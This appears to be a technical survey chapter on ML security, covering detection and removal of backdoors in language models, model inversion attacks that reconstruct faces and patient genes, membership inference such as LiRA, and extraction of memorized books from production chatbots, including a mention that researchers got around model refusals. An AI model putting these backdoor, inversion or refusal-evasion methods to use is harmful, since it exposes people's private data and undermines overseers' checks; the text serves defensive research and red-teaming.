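1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally precede a user's message, and let it continue the text. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.
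2. Find pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each piece in front of ordinary prompts and score its effect on the model.
4. Test the ten most suspicious pieces to see whether any of them sharply changes the model's answers.

Leaving out some corrections, the score in the third step is:

score = γA + δH + ζB

A measures the model's attention to the candidate trigger while processing the rest of the prompt. H measures the randomness of the output, and B measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three measures. A real trigger tends to lower all three, because the prompt then has little influence on the output and the model gives the attacker's response instead.

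The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. When it missed a backdoor, it either failed to pick out the trigger from the leaked text or did not rank the trigger among the ten best candidates.

The scanner doesn't always need to find the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could make the search harder by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

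The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model available only through an online service. Microsoft says the scanner works best on triggers that always produce the same response, and that it may miss other triggers, including those planted to identify a model. The tests covered only language models with up to 14 billion parameters. Lazarus would probably be hard for the scanner to detect, because there are no poisoned training examples for the model to memorize.

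### Inspecting the weights without an original

Edited neurons can look unusual even when testers have nothing to compare them with. Zeng and colleagues gave two AI models up to two hours to examine each checkpoint. They also built an automatic detector that looks for clues such as unusually large weights, and tested it on a smaller set:

| Method | Edited models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged |
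|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 |
| Automatic detector | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |

GPT-6 Astra reached no decision on the other 102 clean models, so it cleared none of the clean models. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of them, but it also cleared 47 of the edited models.

The detector's false alarms would be a serious problem on a public site with thousands of models. If one model in 1,000 had an edit, scanning 1,000 models would produce about 97 false alarms and probably one correct alarm. Testers would need to investigate every alarm by other means. The detector was also trained on Lazarus edits and tested only on them, so it may do worse against other methods.

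### What a failed search proves

A clean scan is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, because testers don't know which kinds of backdoor they are looking for. Suppose 1% of supplied models have a backdoor. If every backdoor resembled the fixed-response ones in Microsoft's test, a clean scan would lower the probability of a backdoor to about 0.1%. If the scanner could detect only half of the kinds attackers use, the probability would still be about 0.6%.

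Syros and colleagues cite a backdoor triggered by the length of the input rather than by a phrase. They also built one that needed both a phrase and a particular tool in the software running the agent. With the tool available, it worked 62.8% of the time on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger one. Without the tool, it never worked, even when the phrase was present. Testers should therefore run the model with the same tools and software that it will have in use.

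The scanner, the comparison with a base model and the search for unusual neurons all need access to the model's internals. Testers who also have the training data could trace suspicious examples to a supplier. None of these checks covers every kind of backdoor, so Zeng and colleagues also recommend testing an agent's surrounding software with a deliberately backdoored model to see whether the agent's permissions and approval rules limit the damage.

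### Removing a backdoor

Defenders can't directly train away a backdoor whose trigger they don't know. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested an indirect method in which the defender plants a second, known backdoor and then trains the model to stop responding to it, hoping that this also removes the original.

In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, planting a second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In about 19% of cases, the original trigger set off the new backdoor's action. The original backdoor survived partly in 10% and fully in 15%. It never survived fully when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, but a defender who doesn't know the original trigger can't be sure of choosing the right type.

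The results improved after the defender removed the second backdoor. When Huang and colleagues trained the model to ignore the known trigger and finish the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they instead trained it to mention the trigger and refuse the harmful action, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. A rate just below 5% can still be dangerous if the model often encounters the trigger.

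Models with several original backdoors were more resistant. Planting another backdoor erased only about 36% of them, although the full procedure brought 19 of 21 below the 5% threshold. A treated model that gave normal answers again still had signs of the original trigger inside it.

Huang and colleagues could check whether their method had worked because they had planted the original backdoors themselves. The owner of a model with an unknown backdoor can't do this, but a red team can test the removal method by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model and keeping its trigger secret from the people who try to remove the backdoor. If the owner has a checkpoint from before the suspected poisoning, returning to it and retraining on checked data is safer than trying to repair the model.

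## Reconstructing training data by model inversion

Model inversion uses a model's answers to infer the data behind them. The first attacks of this kind inferred patients' genes from a drug-dosing model, and later ones recovered faces from face-recognition networks.

### From drug doses to faces

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of two genes. Too little can allow a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Researchers have therefore published models that predict the dose from a patient's genes, age, height, weight and medical history. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) showed that an attacker could use such a model to guess a patient's genes.

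They trained a linear model on 2,644 patients. Their attacker can query the model and knows a patient's stable dose, some background facts, how common each gene variant is, and roughly how accurate the model is. The attacker lists every possible patient record x that fits the known facts, runs each one through the model f, and calculates a weight for each variant v:

weight(v) = sum of P(x) × π(d, f(x)) over all records x with variant v

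P(x) is an estimate of how common the record is, d is the patient's real dose, and π(d, f(x)) is the chance of that dose when the model predicts f(x). The attacker guesses the variant with the greatest weight.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one gene is the only unknown. Its three variants occur in 35%, 40% and 25% of people, and the model predicts weekly doses of 42, 31 and 20 mg for them. The patient takes 22 mg. If the chance of that dose is 5%, 20% and 60% under the three predictions, multiplying each chance by the variant's frequency gives weights of 0.0175, 0.08 and 0.15. The attacker therefore guesses the third variant, even though it is the rarest.

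In the real test, the attack identified one of the genes with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 36% for guessing without the model. A model trained specifically to predict that gene did only about 5 percentage points better than the attack. Accuracy was about 4 points higher for patients in the training data than for other patients, so most of what the attacker learned came from the general link between genes and dose, which any accurate dosing model has to contain.

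An attacker can try every variant of a gene that has only a few, but can't try every possible photograph. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) described attacks that use the confidence values models return with their answers. For a face classifier, the attack uses the gradient to adjust an image's pixels until the chosen person's score is high. It recovered recognizable low-resolution grayscale faces from small networks.

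The same search usually fails on deep networks trained on larger color photographs, because many pixel changes raise the network's score without producing a face. Adversarial examples rely on the same kind of change.

### Searching the inputs of an image generator

*The Secret Revealer* (2020) introduced a way to keep the search among realistic images. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, describe its two stages. The attacker first trains a generator G on public photographs of other people. The generator turns a short list of numbers, z, into an image, G(z). The attacker then searches for the best z:

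minimize over z: L(f(G(z)), y) + λR(z)

Here f is the target model and y is the chosen person. The loss L is low when f assigns the image to that person. R penalizes values of z that tend to give implausible images, and λ balances the two terms.

One round of the search has five steps:

1. Generate the image G(z).
2. Run it through the target model and calculate the loss.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss for every pixel, ∇ₓL.
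4. Convert it into a gradient for z, using ∇_zL = Jᵀ∇ₓL. The table J lists how much each pixel changes when each number in z changes slightly.
5. Move z a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

The three-input classifier from earlier sections, with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a bias of −1, shows why the fourth step matters. Suppose each input is a pixel, and in real images the first two pixels are always equal. A generator that has learned this takes two numbers and returns (z₁, z₁, z₂). At the starting point z = (0.5, 0.4), the generator returns the image (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), which scores −0.3, so the classifier outputs "no".

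The attacker wants a "yes", so the loss is the score with its sign reversed, and λ is zero. The score rises at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1 as z₁ increases and 0.5 as z₂ increases. With a step size of 0.4, z becomes (0.9, 0.6). The new image, (0.9, 0.9, 0.6), scores 0.2 and gets a "yes".

An attacker who adjusted the pixels directly with half that step size would reach (0.9, 0.3, 0.5). This image scores higher, at 0.75, but it could not be real because its first two pixels differ.

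Peng and colleagues measured what share of the pixel gradient lies in directions the generator can follow. For ordinary networks, this share was only slightly higher than for random numbers, so the generator filters out a lot of noise. Averaging the gradient over slightly altered copies of the image removed more noise and consistently improved the attacks they tested.

The attacker doesn't always have to train a generator. The Plug-and-Play Attack (PPA), which researchers often use to test defenses, can work with a ready-made one. It samples many values of z, refines them with the target's gradients, and keeps the most promising results.

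### Attacks with scores or labels only

An attacker with score access can estimate the gradient from queries, as in the attacks on image classifiers described earlier. Searching over z takes fewer queries than searching over pixels because z has far fewer numbers than an image has pixels.

*Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) used an even simpler generator. It adds 1,024 standard patterns to an average face, and the attacker adjusts the strength of each pattern. The target system returns only a score for how similar a submitted image is to an enrolled person. That person's photographs need not be in the training data.

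Each step uses the two-query gradient estimate described earlier, with small random changes to all 1,024 strengths. The attack makes ten trial runs of 500 steps each and continues the best one for 15,000 more. That takes about 40,000 queries, or 22 minutes at the rate Google's image service allowed in 2019.

The researchers attacked a face-recognition network called ArcFace. They replaced one photograph in each matching pair of a standard test with a reconstruction, and measured how well two networks could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. Guessing would score about 50%. ArcFace scored 99.78%, almost the same as with real photographs. FaceNet, which the researchers had not queried during the attack, scored 92.23%, compared with 99.18% for real photographs. On pairs taken at different ages, it scored 82.00%, compared with 91.55% for real photographs.

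Longer searches kept raising the similarity score from ArcFace, the target model, but FaceNet's score leveled off and sometimes fell. The attack had started to exploit peculiarities of ArcFace instead of improving the reconstructed face. Testers should therefore never use the target model to evaluate the reconstructions.

With label-only access, the attacker needs an image that already gets the right label. BREP-MI then tries nearby values of z and moves away from those that lose the label. In the three-pixel example, z = (0.9, 0.6) gets a "yes". Lowering z₁ by 0.3 changes the answer to "no", while lowering z₂ by 0.3 does not. The attacker learns that z₁ matters more and raises it. Another method trains a surrogate model on the target's labels and then runs a white-box attack on the surrogate.

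*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a label-only model inversion attack succeeded 73% of the time against an undefended face classifier.

Black-box attacks can work even when a standard white-box attack fails. Developers often quantize a model, rounding its numbers to a few bits, to save memory. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) describes a white-box attack on two quantized palmprint classifiers that found a zero gradient in one and no available gradient in the other. Attacks using scores or labels still recovered identities from quantized models. An attacker with the weights could probably recover a useful gradient by ignoring the rounding, which also works against defenses that hide gradients.

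Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) go further in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, stating that black-box attacks that use generators can beat equivalent white-box attacks. Their experiments do not compare the two, and a black-box attack can beat a particular white-box attack but not the best possible one. The evidence shows that black-box attackers can often recover a recognizable face, but not that they usually do as well as white-box attackers.

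### What the attacker recovers

The search accepts any image that the model classifies as the chosen person, so it usually produces a typical picture of that person instead of a training photograph. The generator also supplies much of the detail, which it learned from other people's faces.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) separate inversion from memorization with two experiments in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*. In one, they shuffled the names on the training photographs, so the network could fit the names only by memorizing individual photographs. It learned 99.6% of the names, but the inversion attack failed. The reconstructions were a distance of 1.249 from the real photographs, as measured by a face-recognition network, compared with 0.768 for a network trained on the correct names.

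In the other experiment, they deleted 97.8% of the pixels in the training photographs before training. An independent classifier still recognized the right person in 59.2% of the reconstructions, compared with 63.4% for an undefended network of similar accuracy trained on complete photographs. The attack can therefore recover a person's general appearance from a network that never received most of the pixels.

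Researchers disagree about whether model inversion counts as a leak of training data. In *SoK*, a review of reconstruction attacks, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) define the goal of these attacks as recovering the training dataset itself. They note that some researchers consider inversion inadequate for this goal because it produces only a representative example of each class. They also found no agreed definition of reconstruction or measure of its quality. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) count a successful inversion as exposure because it reveals recognizable information about people, such as the geometry of their faces.

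How much a reconstructed image exposes should depend on what its class contains. If each class is one person, a typical image can identify that person, and it makes little difference to them whether it matches a stored photograph. If the class is "tank", a typical image reveals little about any particular photograph, though it may reveal what the model is for. The warfarin attack worked nearly as well on patients outside the training data, so it mostly exposed people whose dose was known, whether or not they were in the study. A red team that needs to know whether a model exposes particular records should also test for membership inference and verbatim leaks.

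### How attack settings change measured leakage

A low success rate for an inversion attack may mean that the model is private, or only that the attack was badly tuned. Smith and colleagues report that researchers often test inversion defenses with a fixed version of PPA, even when the defense changes the gradients the attack depends on.

The tests covered nine defenses, an undefended model, and three models trained with standard techniques that are not meant to protect privacy. Each attack tried to reconstruct the faces of 100 people from either FaceScrub or CelebA, two collections of celebrity photographs. Leakage was the share of reconstructions for which an independent classifier's top prediction was the right person.

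They kept the generator and the target models the same and changed two settings. One change made the initial steps ten times as large, which can carry the search past places where smaller steps get stuck. The other replaced PPA's usual loss with one of two versions of this formula:

L = −(sum over all people j of qⱼ × ln pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the probability the model gives to person j. In the ordinary version, cross-entropy, q is 1 for the chosen person and 0 for everyone else. In the other version, q is about 1.05 for the chosen person and slightly below 0 for everyone else. The gradient for the chosen person's score is p − q. As the model becomes confident, p approaches 1, so the gradient approaches 0 in the ordinary version but stays near −0.05 in the other, where the search can continue to improve the image.

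Smith and colleagues also had a second classifier judge the same images. They had trained it on adversarial examples, so it relied more on visible features of the face. The table gives results for one type of network, ResNet-152, on FaceScrub. "Best" means the highest result from the default attack and the two changed ones:

| Target model | Standard judge: default → best | Robust judge: default → best |
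|---|---|---|
| No defense | 82.3% → 96.9% | 46.3% → 76.4% |
| NegLS (trains the model to be overconfident) | 10.5% → 69.2% | 6.9% → 47.6% |
| TL-DMI (trains only the deeper layers on private data) | 15.1% → 45.9% | 13.1% → 33.8% |
| Trap-MID (plants a decoy pattern for the search to find) | 40.1% → 87.3% | 23.2% → 65.5% |
| MixUp (trains on blended photographs) | 48.8% → 90.6% | 33.1% → 71.9% |
| Strong adversarial training | 43.0% → 63.2% | 90.1% → 96.0% |

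As measured by the standard judge, the model defended with Trap-MID leaked more under the best attack than the undefended model did under the default attack. NegLS's developers had tried a higher learning rate and the cross-entropy loss only separately. Using both raised leakage from 10.5% to 46.7%, and using a different loss with larger steps raised it to 69.2%.

At least one modified attack beat the default attack in 25 of the 26 combinations of model and dataset for this type of network. The gains varied widely. On CelebA, leakage from NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

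The changes also helped much less with IF-GMI, a newer attack that adjusts the generator's internal features as well as z, improving its results on only three of the 13 FaceScrub models and worsening them on most of the others. IF-GMI's default settings already gave 97.6% on the undefended model, so some of the gains in the table come from weak default settings in PPA. The evidence against NegLS is stronger, because its leakage also rose under IF-GMI, from 8.7% to 53.2%.

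None of the changed attacks was designed for a particular defense, although one loss borrowed an idea from NegLS. A red team that studies the defense it is attacking might therefore recover more.

The choice of judge could raise or lower measured leakage. For the model with strong adversarial training, the robust judge raised it from 43.0% to 90.1% on identical images. For the undefended model, the robust judge lowered it from 82.3% to 46.3%, which reversed which of the two models appeared to leak more. Under the default attack, the robust judge gave lower figures for 10 of the 13 FaceScrub models.

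Smith and colleagues treat neither judge as correct. Their results support their claim that the standard judge can miss leakage from robust models, but not the broader claim that it underestimates leakage in general. Testers should report results from both kinds of judge and ask people to compare a sample of the images with real photographs.

### A procedure for rating inversion risk

An enemy who captures a military system may get its image classifier, including the weights. Shumaker and colleagues developed an automated procedure to estimate what such a model would reveal. They call their four measures "losses" because they represent information lost to the attacker, so a higher number is worse:

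1. Choose an inversion attack that fits the attacker's access, and reconstruct several images for each class. In their tests, 10 images per class gave about the same risk score as 50 or 100.
2. Train an evaluation model with a different architecture on separate data. The share of reconstructions that it classifies correctly is the quality loss.
3. Have a vision-language model, which can describe images in words, write a caption for each reconstruction. A text classifier then guesses the class from the caption. Its accuracy is the feature loss.
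4. Have a vision-language model choose a class name for each group of reconstructions directly. Its accuracy is the label loss.
5. Train the evaluation model further on the reconstructions, then test it on the target's real training data. Its accuracy is the model stealing loss.
6. Average the four figures, giving more weight to any that matter more to the owner. A result below 55% is low risk, 55% to 65% is medium, and above 65% is high.

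Tests of the procedure used networks that sort photographs into ten everyday classes, such as birds and trucks. With one captioning model and equal weights, VGG16 scored 69.0%, MobileNetV2 64.3%, and ResNet50 55.9%.

The attack's settings affected both the score and the running time. On a computer with two older graphics processors, an attack that trains its own generator took:

| Training iterations | Running time |
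|---|---|
| 5,000 | 43,760 seconds (about 12 hours) |
| 7,500 | 133,304 seconds (about 37 hours) |
| 10,000 | 173,021 seconds (about 48 hours) |

The longest run gave the highest combined score of the three, 60.7%. A team that stopped after 12 hours would have underestimated the risk.

The trial on military vehicles shows that the average can mislead. The target model sorted images into five classes, including tanks and air defense. Its quality loss was 100%, but the other three measures were between 14.6% and 25.8%. The average of all four was 40.9%, which counts as low risk.

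The vision-language models recognized these vehicles poorly. The captioning model described only 36.3% of real test images correctly, and the labeling model got 11% right, worse than guessing among five classes. Their failure to recognize the reconstructions is therefore weak evidence about whether a military analyst could. After the researchers trained both models and the generator on the vehicle images, the average rose to 46.0%, still in the low band.

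The quality loss has the opposite problem, because the attack saved only images that the target model already classified correctly. Shumaker and colleagues acknowledge that a high score from another classifier doesn't show that an image looks right. Testers who use the procedure should first check every judge on real images and report the four measures separately. The paper doesn't tie its risk bands to any measure of harm, so an owner should not treat a "low" rating as permission to release a model.

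### A possible trade-off with robustness

Adversarial training, the leading defense against perturbed inputs, may make inversion easier. It makes a network's output depend less on faint changes to the input and more on visible features. In a face-recognition network, the gradients then tend to trace the eyes, nose and mouth, which gives the attacker better directions for constructing a face.

Torp and colleagues propose that the reverse also holds. Networks can recognize people partly from faint patterns that no person would notice. A network that relies on these patterns reveals less about a face but is easier to fool. The researchers predicted leakage from 18 undefended and defended models, covering three defenses, using each model's accuracy on ordinary and slightly perturbed images. The fit was very close, with a pseudo-R² of 0.952, where 1 would be perfect.

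In their analysis, a one-percentage-point reduction in leakage was associated with a 0.31-point loss of accuracy on images perturbed by up to 0.0025 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file. At the usual test limit of 8 levels, these models had almost no accuracy with or without a privacy defense. Owners who adopt one of these defenses may therefore lose little useful robustness, unless they would otherwise have used adversarial training.

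Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training to test whether faint patterns cause the privacy gain. They perturbed a photograph of one person until the network mistook that person for another, then trained the network to give the second person's name. Of ten networks, leakage was 6.5% in the five trained this way and 84% in the other five.

Smith and colleagues used modified attacks, but these did not raise leakage from such a network above the default attack's 5.8% on FaceScrub. However, tiny perturbations, of at most 0.00001 on the brightness scale, cut the network's accuracy from 94.1% to 11.9%.

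The original formula predicted leakage poorly for other defenses and training methods, with a pseudo-R² of 0.317. Smith and colleagues fitted a new version to 16 models and tested it on 32 others. Using the best attacks and the robust judge raised its pseudo-R² on those 32 from 0.598 to 0.740 and reduced its typical error from 28 to 16 percentage points.

Robustness has been suggested as an indicator of leakage that does not depend on any particular inversion attack, but the exceptions are too large for it to replace an attack. On FaceScrub, the ResNet-152 models with Trap-MID and TL-DMI were about as accurate as each other on both ordinary and perturbed images, but under the best attack they leaked 87.3% and 45.9% respectively. The same research group wrote both papers, and the evidence covers only image classifiers.

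### Limited outputs and differential privacy

The owner of an online service can reduce what each query reveals by hiding the scores. Making the labels less sensitive to small changes in the input also hinders label-only attacks.

Jin and colleagues stabilize the labels with randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies described earlier. If the label stays the same for every input within distance R, with confidence 1 − α, an attacker who sees the label gains an advantage of at most α/2 in telling the real input from any neighbor within that distance. In their test, smoothing cut the success rate of the label-only attack from 73% to 4%. A milder setting allowed a 21% success rate and kept accuracy at 98.4%.

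This result is compatible with the proposed trade-off, because a network that relies on visible features can help an attacker who has its gradients, while stable labels deprive an outsider of feedback. Smoothing gives no protection if someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without it. Jin and colleagues also found that smoothing did not stop attackers from copying the model's behavior, so a red team should try to invert such a copy.

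Quantizing a model partly protects it against inversion. In tests by Liu and Zhu, reducing a palmprint classifier to 4 bits with their privacy-aware method cut a score-based attack's success rate from 54% to 26%, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 96.6%. Altering the probabilities returned by a quantized iris classifier cut a label-only attack's success rate from 63.3% to 37.3%, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 87.6%.

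Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the result. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of possible models S:

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

In this formula, ε is a privacy budget, unrelated to the perturbation limit for images. A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 1, one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 2.7. If ε is 5, the maximum factor is 148. Developers usually apply differential privacy to neural networks by limiting each example's effect on the gradient and adding random noise during training.

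The guarantee covers individual records, while inversion often recovers what many records have in common. If the guarantee covers one photograph at a time and a person has 20 photographs in the training data, the factor for all 20 together is e^(20ε). Owners who want to protect people should apply the guarantee to all of a person's records at once.

Enough noise can still stop inversion, but it may make the model too inaccurate to be useful. In the test by Jin and colleagues, differentially private training brought the attack's success rate down to about 21% only when the model's accuracy fell to 61.7%. Smoothing achieved the same success rate with 98.4% accuracy.

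Protecting the privacy of patients' genes in a warfarin dosing model could endanger their lives. Fredrikson and colleagues found that an ε of 1 or less prevented their attack. But in simulated clinical trials, models with an ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the usual practice of starting every patient on the same dose, which reveals nothing about their genes. Models with a larger ε were useful to doctors but did not protect the genes. The methods date from 2014, and later ones may do better. Where no method both protects the genes and keeps patients safe, the researchers suggest restricting who can use the model.

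## Detecting membership and extracting memorized text

Testers use membership inference (introduced in the first section) and extraction to find out whether a model exposes particular records. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce a training text. Both tests matter most for models that generate text.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so the simplest membership test guesses that any record with a low loss was in the training set. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* on an image classifier trained on half of the CIFAR-10 images. The test was correct about 60% of the time on an equal mix of training images and unseen images.

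The test failed on the pictures with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable. Only 48% of the pictures in the lowest 1% were members, because some pictures are so easy that the model gets them right without having trained on them. The test worked only for the pictures with the highest loss, where everything in the top 1% was a non-member.

Two membership inference attacks can have the same average accuracy even if only one of them exposes anyone. Suppose one attack identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but the second never gives strong evidence about any individual.

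Testers should report the share of members a test detects at a low false-positive rate. Suppose an attacker screens 100,000 records, 1,000 of which were in the model's training data (members). A test that detects 10% of members with a 0.1% false-positive rate flags 100 members and 99 non-members, so about half of the records it flags are members. Its accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members would be only 55%. A test that is right 60% of the time for both groups would be more accurate on that mix, but it would flag 600 members and 39,600 non-members among the attacker's records.

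### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini, Chien and their co-authors designed a stronger attack, called LiRA, which judges each record by its own standard:

1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar data, so that half of the models train on the record and half do not.
2. Ask each reference model about the record, note its confidence p in the correct answer, and convert this to ln(p/(1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
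3. Fit one bell curve to the models trained with the record and another to the models trained without it.
4. Query the target model, convert its confidence in the same way, and compare the heights of the two curves at that value:

Λ = height of the "with" curve ÷ height of the "without" curve

The attacker flags the record if Λ is above a threshold that keeps false alarms rare.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the converted values average 5 for reference models trained with a picture and 3 for those trained without it, and that both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the target model is 99.3% confident, its converted value is about 5 and Λ is about 7, which suggests membership. For an easier picture, the values might average 5 with or without it in the training data. The same confidence then gives a Λ of 1, which is no evidence either way. The simple loss test would treat both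 pictures alike because the target model is equally confident on each.

With 256 reference models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10, 27.6% on CIFAR-100, and 1.4% on a small language model. At the same false-positive rate, the loss test identified at most 0.1% in each case. Yet LiRA's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 63.8%, compared with 59.4% for the loss test.

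Attackers can save work by using only reference models trained without the record, which they can prepare before choosing which records to test. This version identified 7.1% of members on CIFAR-10.

### Membership inference on language models

Many published membership inference attacks on language models looked successful because researchers tested them on training documents from before the model's cutoff and non-training documents from after it. An attack could then succeed by recognizing newer topics. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad et al., 2026) cites work in which classifiers that never queried the model beat the best reported attacks on several such benchmarks.

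In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing members at random. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 of them for each attack. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

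When the target model had trained once on a typical amount of text for its size, LiRA's AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model. The attack worked better when the model had trained on the same text twice. LiRA's AUC was 0.620 for a 44-million-parameter model that trained once on a dataset and 0.744 for one that trained twice on half of the data.

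Banaei and colleagues gave the attacker an even better reference. They used OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer published the training data and its exact order. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents, chose one from each pair at random, and repeated a late stage of the model's training with the chosen documents swapped in. The developer's own model then served as a near-perfect copy that had never trained on those documents, which no real attacker would have.

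For documents inserted once, the AUC was 0.767, but the attack identified only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 0.2% of the documents tested were members, more than 99% of those it flagged would be non-members. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised the detection rate to 8.8%.

Some documents were much easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each source, the attack caught 52.0% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Repeated scientific papers were also easier:

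| Times the paper appeared | Members caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

The figures for repeated papers are rough, because each comes from only about 100 pairs.

Evidence also adds up across documents. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. A publisher with many articles may therefore be able to prove that a model trained on them, even if the author of a single article couldn't. But the publisher needs similar articles that the model didn't train on. In the experiment, held-out papers also became more predictable, because the model had trained on other papers like them. This increase was larger than the effect of membership itself, so a comparison with unrelated text could lead to a false accusation.

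Most of the evidence remained after the developer's full post-training turned the model into a chat assistant, with about 89% of the average effect intact.

Fine-tuned models may leak more. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.862 and 0.910 for two small models fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer records should test the fine-tuned model separately, even if the original model did well.

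### The standard extraction test

A model has memorized a text if its weights encode it, and the text is extractable if a prompt can get the model to reproduce it. Testers usually take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50 (about 38 words). They normally have the model output its most probable token at every step, so each text gets one attempt and a yes-or-no result.

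*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how always taking the model's likeliest next token can miss memorized text. In one example, the model got the first 36 tokens right, but the next correct token was its second choice, so it took a different one and never returned to the original. When the model instead chose randomly among its 40 likeliest tokens at each step, in proportion to their probabilities, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage.

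They therefore measure the chance of extracting a text at least once in n tries:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance that the text appears on a single try. A text that appears on average once in 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 tries and a 95% chance in about 3,000. The number of tries matters because an attacker looking for a credit card number can generate many candidates and check which one works. The researchers set no general limit for acceptable risk, since extracting a common phrase matters less than extracting someone's personal details. An owner could base the limit on how many queries an attacker can afford or the service allows.

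A text that a membership test identifies as training data can still be hard to extract. In the 2025 experiments, Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data, and 713 of them were. The easiest of those to extract would have taken about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success. An owner worried about both kinds of leak has to test for each.

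### Books from production models

Extraction has become evidence in copyright disputes. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than 100 pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. In November 2025, a Munich court held that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to decide that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract.

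In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, published tests of four commercial models. They gave each model a short passage from the start of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but the researchers had to get around refusals by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

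| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The costs don't include the attempts to get around refusals. The table can't be used to rank the models by risk, because the researchers used different settings for each model and reported the most successful run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0%, or about 3,200 words, doesn't show how much of the book it had memorized.

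The researchers tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them under copyright in the US. Most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94% of four books, including George Orwell's *1984*, which is still under copyright in the US.

Ahmed and colleagues ran the tests in August and September 2025 and told the four companies about them that September. Ninety days later, the method still worked on some of the systems. The companies have since released newer models, which the study did not cover.

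### When matching text proves memorization

A model can reproduce a training text without having memorized it, most simply when the prompt contains the text and asks the model to repeat it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious example. An earlier method searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and treats success as a sign of memorization. With Llama 2 13B, the method succeeds on a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

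Cooper and colleagues argue that testers must run the same procedure on comparable text that the model cannot have seen. The unseen texts should match the suspected training texts in source, format and length. If a suspected text gets a higher score than nearly all of the unseen ones, predictability alone is an unlikely explanation:

p-value = (1 + number of unseen texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

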